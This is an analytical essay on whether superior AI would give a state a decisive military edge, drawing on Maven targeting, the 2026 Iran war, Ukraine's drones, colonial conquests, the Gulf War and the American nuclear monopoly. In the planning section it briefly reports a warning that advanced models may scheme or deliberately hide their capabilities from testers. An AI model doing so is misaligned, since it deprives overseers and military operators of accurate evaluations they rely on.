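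To disable an enemy, an attacker who finds a flaw must still reach the right machine, understand what it controls and hope that nobody repairs the flaw first. Defenders can use similar models to find and fix the same weaknesses, so the leader's advantage lasts only until they do. Organisations that run old equipment are often slow to install repairs, which helps the attacker.

Weisiger thinks that cyberwar is where AGI would most plausibly outperform people, but he points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use whatever it had. Critical systems can also sit behind an "air gap", with no connection to outside networks, and he sees no reliable way for an AI to get across one. The Stuxnet program did cross such a gap, damaging Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it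 in on a portable drive. But that attack took long preparation against a single facility, and disabling a whole country's forces would require many such successes on the same day.

### Intelligence analysis

For years the American military collected far more images than its analysts could look at. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's main answer to this problem. Palantir builds Maven, which uses image-recognition models to mark possible targets in drone and satellite pictures. Maven combines these with radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike each target. An officer can order the strike from the same screen.

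Much of Maven's benefit comes from putting all the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalls that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in Iraq. An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

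These gains are large, but the staffing comparison comes from an exercise, where no real enemy was trying to fool the sensors. The work also depends on human and organisational changes. Analysts must check what the software has marked, and somebody must keep the underlying maps current, because faster analysis of wrong maps will produce wrong targets more quickly.

A more advanced AI might discover things that cameras can't observe. Pruet and colleagues distinguish "social secrets", such as what ministers said in a private meeting, from "technological secrets" about how the physical world works. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it hidden for years before other researchers rediscovered and published it. A sufficiently capable AI might similarly rediscover a rival's weapons secrets without any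 spying. This could help a leader, but it would also help followers catch up once they had comparable models.

### Planning and command

AI can draft plans, compare options and update them as reports arrive, but people still have to give it data, decide which orders it may issue and train officers to work with it. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to link the sensors and weapons of all its services into one command network. According to a CSIS summary of auditors' findings, by April 2025 the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work and no way to track progress towards concrete goals. The services were duplicating one another's efforts, and restrictive rules kept them from sharing data.

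Even swapping one model for another takes time. When a dispute led the Pentagon to look for a replacement for Anthropic's Claude in Maven, its research chief, Emil Michael, said that classified networks take "a lot of work to integrate on". That complicates Pete Hegseth's plan to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Testing is also difficult. Dumbacher warns that advanced models may scheme or deliberately hide what they can do from testers, and that operators may trust the models too readily.

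Compute might also not be immediately available to the military in a crisis, because most American AI chips belong to companies that use them for commercial work. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how long a government would need to redirect the chips after deciding to do so. A country with fewer chips might be better prepared for a short war if it could redirect them faster.

### Can better plans and greater speed win?

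Weisiger argues that even a perfect planner would often lose. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which is a good defence against a cleverer enemy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks at random will on average win a third of the rounds and draw a third, even against a superintelligence.

Weisiger's main historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent their tanks through the Ardennes forest. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AI might have identified this as the best gamble available, but the plan would still have been risky. Against a well-prepared defence in depth, with dispersed and hidden troops, Weisiger thinks an AI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would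 still be heavy. AI would also help the defenders.

He does expect real benefits. Drone swarms could overwhelm local defences, and constant surveillance could make it hard for troops to hide. Armies unprepared for modern war would fall even further behind. He expects much smaller gains against an advanced army without AGI, partly because ordinary AI would already provide much of the speed.

The strongest reply is the OpenAI paper's passage on planning depth, meaning how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably see. Some moves look good at first and turn out badly only later. For example, a supply route might seem attractive for five steps but leave an army stranded at the sixth. A staff that improved from seeing three steps ahead to seeing five would still take the route, but with one more step it would see the danger and avoid it. A side that can see further ahead can also set traps that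 the other side cannot detect.

This weakens Weisiger's argument about unpredictability. Choosing at random protects a player who understands the options, but it doesn't help much if every option the player can see leads into a trap. The advantage might also arrive suddenly, so modest past gains from AI would be a poor guide to later ones.

The strength of the reply depends on how predictable war is. A planner with a 90 percent chance of predicting each step correctly has about a 53 percent chance of getting six in a row right and a 28 percent chance of getting twelve. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95 percent would nearly double the twelve-step figure, to 54 percent. But some errors occur because nobody knows the relevant facts, such as whether a bridge will hold or a tired unit will fight, and a more intelligent planner would still make them. An opponent with a slightly weaker AI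 might also see far enough ahead to avoid the trap.

Some military writers reject this way of estimating. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human ability within about a decade and thinks it will totally and immediately disrupt strategy. That may be right about a true superintelligence, whose inventions nobody can list in advance. But it would still have to get its inventions built, and predicting total disruption doesn't explain how it would do that faster than its opponents could respond.

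### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly opponents respond. Small attack drones usually depend on a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy can jam. One solution is to put AI on the drone so that it can follow its target for the last part of the flight after losing the signal. Another is to replace the radio link with a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed. Both sides have used so many of these cables that Dumbacher describes fields of them across the battlefield.

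The cable illustrates Stokes's point about cost-effectiveness. It solves much the same problem as onboard AI without using any AI, although it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Defenders have also found cheap countermeasures. Weisiger mentions netting alongside more sophisticated jammers, and a net works equally well whether a human or a computer is piloting the drone.

Drones have still changed the war a great deal. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used explosive drone boats and missiles to push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast. On land, drones made it dangerous to gather troops for an attack. But through 2025 people steered most drones for most of the flight, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. And at sea, drones most clearly helped the weaker power. Paul Scharre (2026), a specialist in military AI, argues that cheap drones and AI are eroding the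 technological advantage the United States once had.

### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven AI system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that these included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

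The first day was not typical. The 38-day total averages about 340 targets a day, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Planners can prepare a long target list before a war starts, but afterwards they have to find new targets and get aircraft and munitions ready again. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed. The figures show that the military could strike very quickly, but not how much slower it would have been without AI.

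They also don't show whether the targets were the right ones. On the first day an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. Klare describes a preliminary assessment in which US Central Command found that its maps did not show the change to civilian use, and that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. It remains unclear whether AI contributed.

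Either explanation points to a weakness in a fast targeting system. Giving each of 1,000 targets ten minutes of human attention would take about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day. The United States could easily staff that. But ten minutes with an outdated map might not be enough to discover a school, and officers who see the software get hundreds of targets right may stop looking carefully. Careful checking would slow down a campaign that the system is meant to speed up.

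The political results were much less impressive than the number of strikes. President Trump had said at the start that the war would open the way for Iranians to rise up, but Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026) reports that months of fighting did not dislodge the clerical leadership. In June Trump signed an initial deal under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium. In return, Washington made a major concession by waiving sanctions and letting Iran sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

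The deal soon ran into trouble over the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Gulf's oil. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How Iran's 'golden weapon' of Hormuz became a bigger priority*, describe control of the strait as more important to Tehran than its nuclear programme. Holland and Alashray (2026), in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, reported that ships passing without Iran's approval came under fire in July and that Trump declared the ceasefire over. In November Iran was still refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). An American naval blockade was in place by then. Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, reported that the two governments had by then reached a stalemate in which each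 thought it would benefit from waiting.

Analysts disagree about whether Iran came out ahead in the war. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, wrote in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues that Iran is losing the long contest, but even it advises preserving the gains already made rather than seeking an "unattainable final victory".

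Both can be partly right, since a country can lose much of its air defence and industry and still be able to threaten tankers. The United States was also far stronger than Iran before Maven existed, so the war cannot show how much AI affected the outcome. But it is direct evidence about the last step, turning military force into political control. Weisiger had predicted that this step would be difficult, citing Iraq and Afghanistan. He also expects people to resist more stubbornly if they suspect an AI-equipped enemy of manipulating them. In Iran, American forces could find and hit hundreds of targets a day, but after nearly nine months Washington still had not settled who would control the strait or what would happen to the uranium.

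## Colonial conquest and the Gulf War as comparisons

The war on Iran offers little evidence of what a new and much larger technological gap would do, so writers who expect AI to decide wars outright cite earlier wars instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues make their comparison with the conquistadors and the Aztecs in a single sentence and don't explain how the Spanish won. Amodei imagines a data centre holding 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on strategy, another 10 million on drone manufacture and so on. He compares its opponents to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the defeat of Iraq in 1991, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to give as large a military advantage.

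These comparisons assume very different speeds of progress. The Middle Ages ended about 450 years before the Second World War, so Amodei's comparison implies that each year of AI would equal some 150 years of ordinary military progress. Aschenbrenner's comparison roughly implies that a two-year lead equals 25 years of progress, or about 12 for each year. Amodei's matchup of Marines and medieval swordsmen is hypothetical, so it only illustrates how large he expects the gap to be. Evidence about the effects of such gaps has to come from actual wars.

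### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to the Macmillan textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital of perhaps 200,000 people. His guns were few and slow to load, but his men had steel swords and armour. The Aztecs fought with wooden clubs edged with volcanic glass and had never seen horses.

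The summer of 1520 was a rough test of what this equipment could do. Cortés had just absorbed a second Spanish force, twice the size of his own, that had come to arrest him. But when the people of the capital rebelled, they besieged the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés attacked again with about 1,000 Spaniards and won. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* estimates that by then he also had between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. Even at the lower figure, Spaniards made up little more than 1 percent of his army. He had also built 13 boats to control the lake around the city.

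Smallpox had arrived between the two battles. It killed the new Aztec ruler and many of his soldiers, while most Spaniards were immune. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. But the disease killed Cortés's allies too, so it can't by itself explain why his side won.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Impacts essay and says he is no historian, thinks experience and diplomacy made up for a modest technological lead. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He points to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513 without help from any epidemic, sometimes against enemies with more cannon. Albuquerque's success shows that small forces could win without smallpox, although taking a port is much easier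 than taking an empire.

Spanish technology probably mattered most because it attracted allies. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought Cortés before joining him. Its failure to destroy his small force showed that he would be a useful partner. Other towns resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. After the victory, the Spanish took control of their allies as well.

### Steamships, quinine and rapid-fire guns

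A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that disease also explains why Europeans took so much longer to conquer Africa, where people were used to Old World infections. In tropical Africa, malaria killed the invaders. The historian Daniel Headrick describes malaria as one of the obstacles to conquest in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Pruet and colleagues cite the book for an example of technology extending military reach.

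In Headrick's account, different inventions helped Europeans enter a region, defeat its armies and hold it. Steamships let them travel up rivers. In 1842 steamers helped a British fleet get up the Yangtze and block the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and the Chinese government made peace. Quinine protected crews from malaria. An expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost dozens of Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 William Baikie gave his men quinine every day and spent months on the river without losing any of them.

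Guns improved soon afterwards. Soldiers could load the new breech-loading rifles lying down and fire them several times faster than muskets, and the Maxim gun of 1884 could fire about 600 rounds a minute. Telegraph cables and railways then let small garrisons call for help and receive it quickly. These tools depended on one another, since a crew dying of malaria could not use a Maxim gun. Headrick emphasizes means more than motives, arguing that the inventions made conquest cheap enough for governments to attempt it in places they had previously left alone.

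The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that this superiority came very late. Between about 1500 and 1800, the Europeans who went overseas were mostly small bands of adventurers or employees of trading companies, without the large drilled armies that historians credit for Europe's rise. They depended on local allies and often deferred to local rulers. In 1662 a Chinese commander expelled the Dutch from Taiwan, and in 1690 the English East India Company had to ask the Mughal emperor for pardon after losing a war. Europeans did better at sea, but Sharman thinks this was partly because the great Asian empires cared mainly about land. Those empires conquered far more people in this period than Europeans did in Asia.

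Geoffrey Parker, whose work Sharman criticises, gives more credit to European ships and artillery forts, which let tiny garrisons survive until help came. But surviving in a coastal fort is far less than dominating a continent. If Sharman is right, the first three centuries of European expansion are weak evidence that better weapons produce empires, and the evidence for that claim must come mainly from the nineteenth century.

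### Omdurman and Adwa

Two battles fought within three years of each other show how much depended on the defenders' weapons. At Omdurman in 1898, an army under British command attacked the Mahdist state, an Islamic government in Sudan. At Adwa in 1896, Italy tried to make Ethiopia its protectorate by force. Historians' estimates vary, especially for the African armies.

| | Omdurman, 2 September 1898 | Adwa, 1 March 1896 |
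|---|---|---|
| Invaders | About 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | About 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops |
| Defenders | About 52,000 Mahdists | About 100,000 Ethiopians |
| Invaders' weapons | Modern rifles, about 80 artillery pieces and over 40 Maxim guns, including those on gunboats | Modern rifles and 56 artillery pieces |
| Defenders' weapons | Mostly spears and swords, with perhaps 15,000 older rifles | Mostly rifles, many of them modern, with about 40 artillery pieces |
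| Invaders killed | 48 | 6,000 to 7,000 |
| Defenders killed | About 11,000 | 4,000 to 6,000 |

At Omdurman the Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight, and gunfire killed most of them before they came close. They lost more than 200 times as many men as the invaders. But the new weapons protected the invaders only when they fought at a distance. Nearly half of the invaders' dead were from one cavalry regiment, the 21st Lancers, which charged into a hidden hollow full of Mahdists and had to fight at close quarters.

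The Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying rifles from several European countries. Italy supplied some while it hoped to make him a client. He also had more than five times as many men as the Italians, whose brigades lost contact with one another during a night march with poor maps. His modern rifles stopped the Italians from making up for their smaller numbers with firepower, as the British did at Omdurman in 1898. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later in 1896.

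The result lasted only as long as the weapons were comparable. In 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and took the capital in seven months. Ethiopia could buy rifles but had no industry to build the newer weapons. A country that imports AI might be in the same position, whereas China makes its own models and much of its own hardware.

### Checking the Gulf War figures

American generals promoted the 1991 Gulf War as revealing the future of warfare, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*. Aschenbrenner uses it in much the same way, describing a 100-hour ground war in which the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

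A chronology from the US Department of Defense shows that the 100-hour ground war followed an air campaign that began on 17 January, more than five weeks earlier. By the time ground troops advanced, air attacks had destroyed about 48 percent of the Iraqi tanks in the area, according to *Victory Misunderstood*, by the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996).

The figure of 292 seems to cover only the American dead, and accidents caused about half of those deaths. An online compilation, *Civilian Casualties in Persian Gulf War* (2010), lists 148 Americans killed in battle and 145 in accidents, plus 86 British, French and Arab dead, for a total of 379. It also cites an estimate of 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi soldiers killed, near the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range.

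His total for Iraqi tanks is reasonable. US Central Command estimated soon after the war that Iraq had lost 3,700 of its 4,280 tanks, according to GulfLINK, a Pentagon site on the war. Air attacks accounted for many of these, so the figures don't show that coalition tanks won by a hundred to one in tank-to-tank fighting. The 31 coalition tanks probably include damaged ones. GAO's *Performance of Bradley and Abrams* counted 23 Abrams tanks, the main American type, as destroyed or damaged. American or allied fire hit seven of the nine destroyed, and American troops blew up the other two to prevent their capture. GAO attributed no destroyed Abrams to Iraqi fire, though Biddle counts four that Iraqi gunners knocked out in a single battle.

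Aschenbrenner's weakest claim is that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. Early estimates of the Iraqi army's size were much too high, and Biddle concludes that the coalition clearly outnumbered it overall. Yet in some of the most one-sided battles, the Iraqis had at least as many troops as their attackers. The war was still very one-sided even by the corrected figures, as the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory.

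### Skill and technology in 1991

Biddle argues that neither technology nor poor Iraqi soldiering alone explains why the attackers' losses in the Gulf War were so low. US Marines in 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest models. At an American training centre in the Mojave Desert, expert crews playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks almost always beat visiting units with the best American equipment. But armies as unskilled as Iraq's had inflicted heavier losses on their attackers in earlier wars, even though they lost.

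He answers that new technology made mistakes far more damaging. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, parked its tanks behind loose piles of sand, which stood out on the flat desert and barely slowed a shell. Its forward posts failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews had left their tanks for shelters, and some mistook the first American tank shells for another air raid.

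These errors combined on 26 February during a sandstorm at 73 Easting, a map line in the Iraqi desert. Three American cavalry troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. American analysts later built a detailed computer simulation of the battle and reran it under different conditions.

| Simulated conditions | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| The battle as fought | 2 |
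| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but stay behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Americans lack heat-detecting sights, Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| Americans lack those sights and control of the air, Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a straggling line, Iraqis make both mistakes | More than 25 |

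When both mistakes were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, even with all their technology. Their sights could detect a distant tank through the sandstorm, but not one that stayed below ground level until the Americans came close. Biddle concludes that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes wars between skilled armies much less.

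Daryl Press, another political scientist, replied that technology and skill were each enough to produce a rout. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, summarises Press's evidence. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat back an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks fought Abrams tanks at close range and still lost badly, which Press attributed to the Abrams's armour. Biddle answers that defending is easier than attacking. He adds that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin scored at most 11 hits, so the battle shows very little about a skilled defence.

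Press and Biddle also asked different questions. Press wanted to explain why the losing side was routed, while Biddle wanted to explain why the winner's losses were unprecedentedly low. A country that expects to fight an AI-equipped enemy would want to know Press's answer, because losing is bad enough however heavy the winner's losses are. But Biddle's question matters for judging whether an advantage is decisive, because a decisive military advantage means winning with acceptable losses, and no commander would willingly lose 70 percent of a force in an afternoon.

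Biddle's simulation is also more favourable to Aschenbrenner's argument than it first appears. The simulated Iraqis were as competent as the Americans except for the mistakes under study, and a single serious mistake was still enough for the Americans to annihilate them. Very few armies could avoid every such mistake. A larger technological gap might defeat even a flawless defence, although one simulated battle in open desert can't show whether it would. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, two of Biddle's other critics, thought he relied too heavily on this one engagement.

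AI could change the relationship between skill and technology because it can supply some of the skill. The Iraqi mistakes were simple. A one-word radio message would have given the warning, and a modest AI system could have recognized an outpost's silence as a sign of attack or told crews that their positions were too exposed. A country three years behind in AI might therefore still avoid the mistakes that made the 1991 war so one-sided. China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese military writers overlooked the importance of skill in the Gulf War. If so, even an ordinary AI adviser might be especially valuable to China's forces.

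### Winning battles and ruling afterwards

In 1991 the coalition aimed to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which didn't require governing Iraqis. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, praises the United States for stopping there. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and The National Interest's *America's Success in the Gulf War Forever Changed the World* says the United States struggled with the remaining political problem for twelve years, then made it much worse by invading.

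That invasion took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. President Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May, by which time about 140 American troops had died. Nearly 4,500 had died by the time American forces left in 2011. Occupation forces needed to know who was planting bombs, and precision weapons couldn't identify the bombers. They also had to build a police force that Iraqis would obey, after the occupation authorities had dismissed the old army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without work.

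In Vietnam, American forces won most of the large battles but couldn't create a southern government able to survive without them. They withdrew in 1973, and Saigon fell two years later. In Afghanistan in 2001, local militias with American air support overthrew the Taliban in about two months. This somewhat resembled Cortés's use of allies. But the new government never became strong enough to survive alone, and it collapsed as the Americans left in 2021. In each case the weaker side could succeed by surviving until the Americans gave up.

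Colonial history has many counterexamples. After Omdurman, Britain dominated Sudan until 1956 with never more than a few hundred British administrators. It could do so because it found local partners and, for most of that period, faced no well-armed national movement. Such movements are now much more common, and rifles and explosives are cheap. AI surveillance and machine police might reduce a conqueror's dependence on local help, but no occupying power has yet shown that they can replace that help.

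A hegemon might be able to disarm its rivals without occupying them and leave them to govern themselves, as the United Nations tried to do with Iraq after 1991. Inspectors, backed by sanctions and the threat of air strikes, destroyed most of Iraq's chemical weapons and dismantled its nuclear programme. The policy worked better than the US government realised, since American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. But it also shows how hard it is for the stronger side to feel safe, because the United States went to war over weapons that no longer existed even though it had complete military superiority over Iraq and good access to its airspace.

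### What would carry over to AI

Surprise would probably help an AI-equipped attacker much as it helped earlier ones. An opponent can't prepare for a weapon it has never imagined, and it may be defeated before it can correct its first mistakes. But the benefit fades if the war continues. The Aztecs learned to avoid open ground where horses could charge, and an industrial state with its own AI would probably learn faster.

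The comparison is most useful for showing how several advantages can combine. The steamships, quinine and guns that Headrick describes each removed a different obstacle. In 1991, control of the air led Iraqi crews to abandon their tanks, which made the ground attack much easier. AI might improve sensors, planning, cyberattacks and production together, and the total gain would then be greater than the sum of the separate gains. Local allies could increase the effect further, although a rival power could also arm the other side.

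None of the defeated states could make the weapons that beat them, and their soldiers had little chance to study those weapons beforehand. China and Russia have spies, research laboratories and arms industries, and either would have plenty of time to interfere with a buildup like the coalition's, which took five months in Saudi Arabia. According to critics cited by Rochlin and Demchak, the Gulf War resembled a series of structured training exercises after the first few days of air combat. A great power would be unlikely to allow its opponent such favourable conditions.

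Neither the Aztecs nor the Mahdists could strike their invaders' homelands, and Iraq could reach coalition bases only with inaccurate missiles. On 25 February 1991 one of these hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers, the coalition's largest single loss of life in the war. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted the missile never fired, because a timing error in its software had grown over 100 hours of continuous running. The coalition already had complete control of the air. The missile carried a conventional warhead, but a nuclear one could have destroyed the base and much of the city around it.

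## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Those years are the closest historical case of one state alone holding a revolutionary weapon, but the monopoly brought the United States very little obedience from its main rival, the Soviet Union.

### Four years and few bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. On 20 August Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, according to the historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Talks at the United Nations on international control began in 1946 and failed. The Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, and tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

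The number of American bombs was secret for decades. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. One megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | American bombs | Combined force (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
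| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The United States could have used even fewer bombs at short notice than these small numbers suggest. On 3 April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bombs from the army, gave President Truman a report with the number of bombs left blank. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the number aloud. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes Truman as visibly shocked. There were probably enough parts for about seven bombs, but none had been assembled, and the civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up.

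Plutonium production was also in trouble. The graphite in the reactors was swelling and bending the tubes inside. The army had shut down one of the three reactors to keep it in reserve, and the other two were running at reduced power. Uranium ore was scarce, yet the process for extracting plutonium sent most of the uranium into waste tanks.

Getting the bombs to a target was just as difficult. Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* counts 30 to 35 bombers that could carry them until mid-1948, all of which needed foreign bases to reach Soviet territory. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the crews together could prepare two a day, so preparing the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack in which no bomber crew hit its target.

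*History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, dates the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949. The United States was therefore both the sole nuclear power and able to mass-produce bombs for only about five months.

### What an atomic attack would have achieved

In 1949 Harmon, Rice and colleagues, six officers from the army, navy and air force, assessed the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*. They expected it to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet government surrender. They thought most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight, and that the Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would slow it later.

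The officers were told to make the generous assumptions that all the bombs would get through and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. In LeMay's exercise, half would have landed within 10,100 feet. If the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, only about 6 percent would have landed within 3,000 feet.

Soviet strength on land made this a serious problem. In 1949 the Western powers had about ten divisions available in Europe. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and about four times as many at home. American planners thought it could overrun the continent in two to six months. They may have exaggerated, but Avey doubts that the error was large enough to matter. The plan was to retreat to Britain and the Suez area, bomb Soviet cities, raise a new army and then invade the continent, as the Allies had done in 1944.

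The committee still considered the bomb a major asset and wanted to use it early in any war. But the United States did not have a decisive military advantage, because defeating the Soviet Union would probably have required another world war, with Western Europe under Soviet occupation for much of it.

### Why the threat carried little weight

Stalin decided early that he must not seem afraid. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, American diplomats hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible, but the Soviets became more stubborn. Holloway explains that Stalin feared any concession would invite further pressure. He could also reasonably doubt that Truman would destroy Moscow over who governed Romania.

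Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. He kept the bombs out of military hands, and most of the wartime army went home. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, but told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them. A few people, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to exploit the monopoly before it ended, but Truman never adopted the idea.

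Secrecy may have helped a little by hiding how few bombs there were, but it also kept Americans from judging their own position. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in a 1949 speech that only a handful of officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists reproduced the speech in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

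### The Berlin blockade

After the war the victors divided Germany into four zones, and Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone, into four sectors. In early 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to build a West German state from their zones. Stalin saw this as the first step towards a revived Germany allied with the West. On 18 June the Americans announced a new currency for the western zones. Soviet forces stopped road traffic to Berlin the next day and rail and river traffic on 24 June. Stalin hoped either to reopen the question of Germany's future or to force the Western powers out of the city.

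General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy. Truman and Secretary of State George Marshall chose a less risky course, according to a history quoted by Dickinson College, and Western aircraft flew in supplies. In July Truman also sent to Europe B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima. He meant to hint that he might defend the region with nuclear weapons, although these particular aircraft could not carry them.

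The airlift worked partly because Soviet forces let it. They didn't jam the radars that guided the planes, their officers kept helping to manage the air routes, and they allowed a good deal of trade between West Berlin and the surrounding Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. He had failed to stop the creation of a West German state, and the Soviet Union now formally recognised Western access to the city.

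Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the bomb. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov emphasise that it failed to prevent the crisis. In their view, Stalin thought that losing western Germany would be worse than confronting the only nuclear power. Avey emphasises Stalin's caution once the crisis began. He argues that Soviet leaders chose an isolated target, made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat partly because they feared a nuclear attack. They did fear one in general. After the Soviet test, Stalin remarked that if it had been delayed another year or so, the bomb might have been "tested" on his own country.

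Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb when making decisions about Berlin. Other motives could explain the same caution. Stalin at first expected the airlift to fail, in which case he would win without fighting. The Soviet zone needed the trade. And the Soviet Union, which had recently lost more than 20 million people, had good reason to avoid a war with the United States, whatever weapons the Americans had.

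If the monopoly was the main thing holding Stalin back, he should have become bolder once it ended. He did agree to help North Korea invade the South in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, but Holloway thinks that the communist victory in China did more than the bomb to change his mind. Holloway notes that in September 1949, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, its leadership had told North Korea not to attack.

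In Holloway's view, the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. This view fits the Berlin evidence best. The monopoly probably limited how far Stalin would go, but it gave the Americans little control over what he did within that limit.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions. In March 1946 a group led by Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, proposed an international authority to own or run everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to large reactors. Any nationally owned large reactor would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess whether it was for electricity or weapons. The group left out any mention of punishment to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union.

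Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties. The version he announced on 14 June 1946 would have worked roughly as follows.

1. Countries would sign a treaty with "immediate and certain" punishment for violations. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over such punishment.
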